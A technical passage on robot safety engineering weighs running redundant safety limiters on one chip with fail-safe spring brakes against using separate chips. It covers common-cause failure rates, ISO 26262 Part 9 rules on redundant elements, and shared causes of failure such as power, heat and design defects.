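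Connecting the example robot's LiDAR and motor controller directly to the island would be safer, because the limiter could then read distances and stop the motors without Linux.

### The case for one chip

A fault that stops the whole chip needn't be dangerous. Many machines have brakes that springs close and electric power holds open. If the robot has such brakes, and the safety partition must keep renewing the signal that holds them open, the brakes close and stop the robot when the chip crashes or loses power. The rules for identical redundant elements in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 Part 9 reflected this reasoning. A team could lower the ASIL of each element by showing either that the elements were sufficiently independent or that the shared causes of failure led to a safe state.

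For this robot, such brakes make it less likely that both limiters fail dangerously together than a second chip would. Suppose nine in ten of a limiter's failures simply stop it. With the brakes, these failures are no longer dangerous, so the dangerous failure rate in the earlier calculation falls from 1,000 FIT to 100. Even at a β of 25%, two limiters on one chip then fail dangerously together about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, compared with 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ for two limiters on separate chips with a β of 5% but no such brakes.

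In the remaining failures, such as the fast clock, the chip keeps running but gives wrong results. Rushby considered these malfunctions worse than a loss of function, and brakes alone don't help with them. Where switching an element off doesn't prevent the danger, Part 9 also required the team to show that the independent elements would remain available. A drone's builders would have to meet that requirement.

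Separate chips can also fail together. Meany notes that when an on-chip monitor fails together with the circuit it checks, the cause is often electrical interference, the power supply or heat, and that a monitor on a separate chip would probably have the same problem. Two boards in one robot may share a battery, a fan and a metal case, and if they use the same model of chip, they also share its design defects. To gain much from a second chip, builders should choose a simple controller of a different design, with its own voltage regulator and clock, that can cut motor power without waiting for the main chip.
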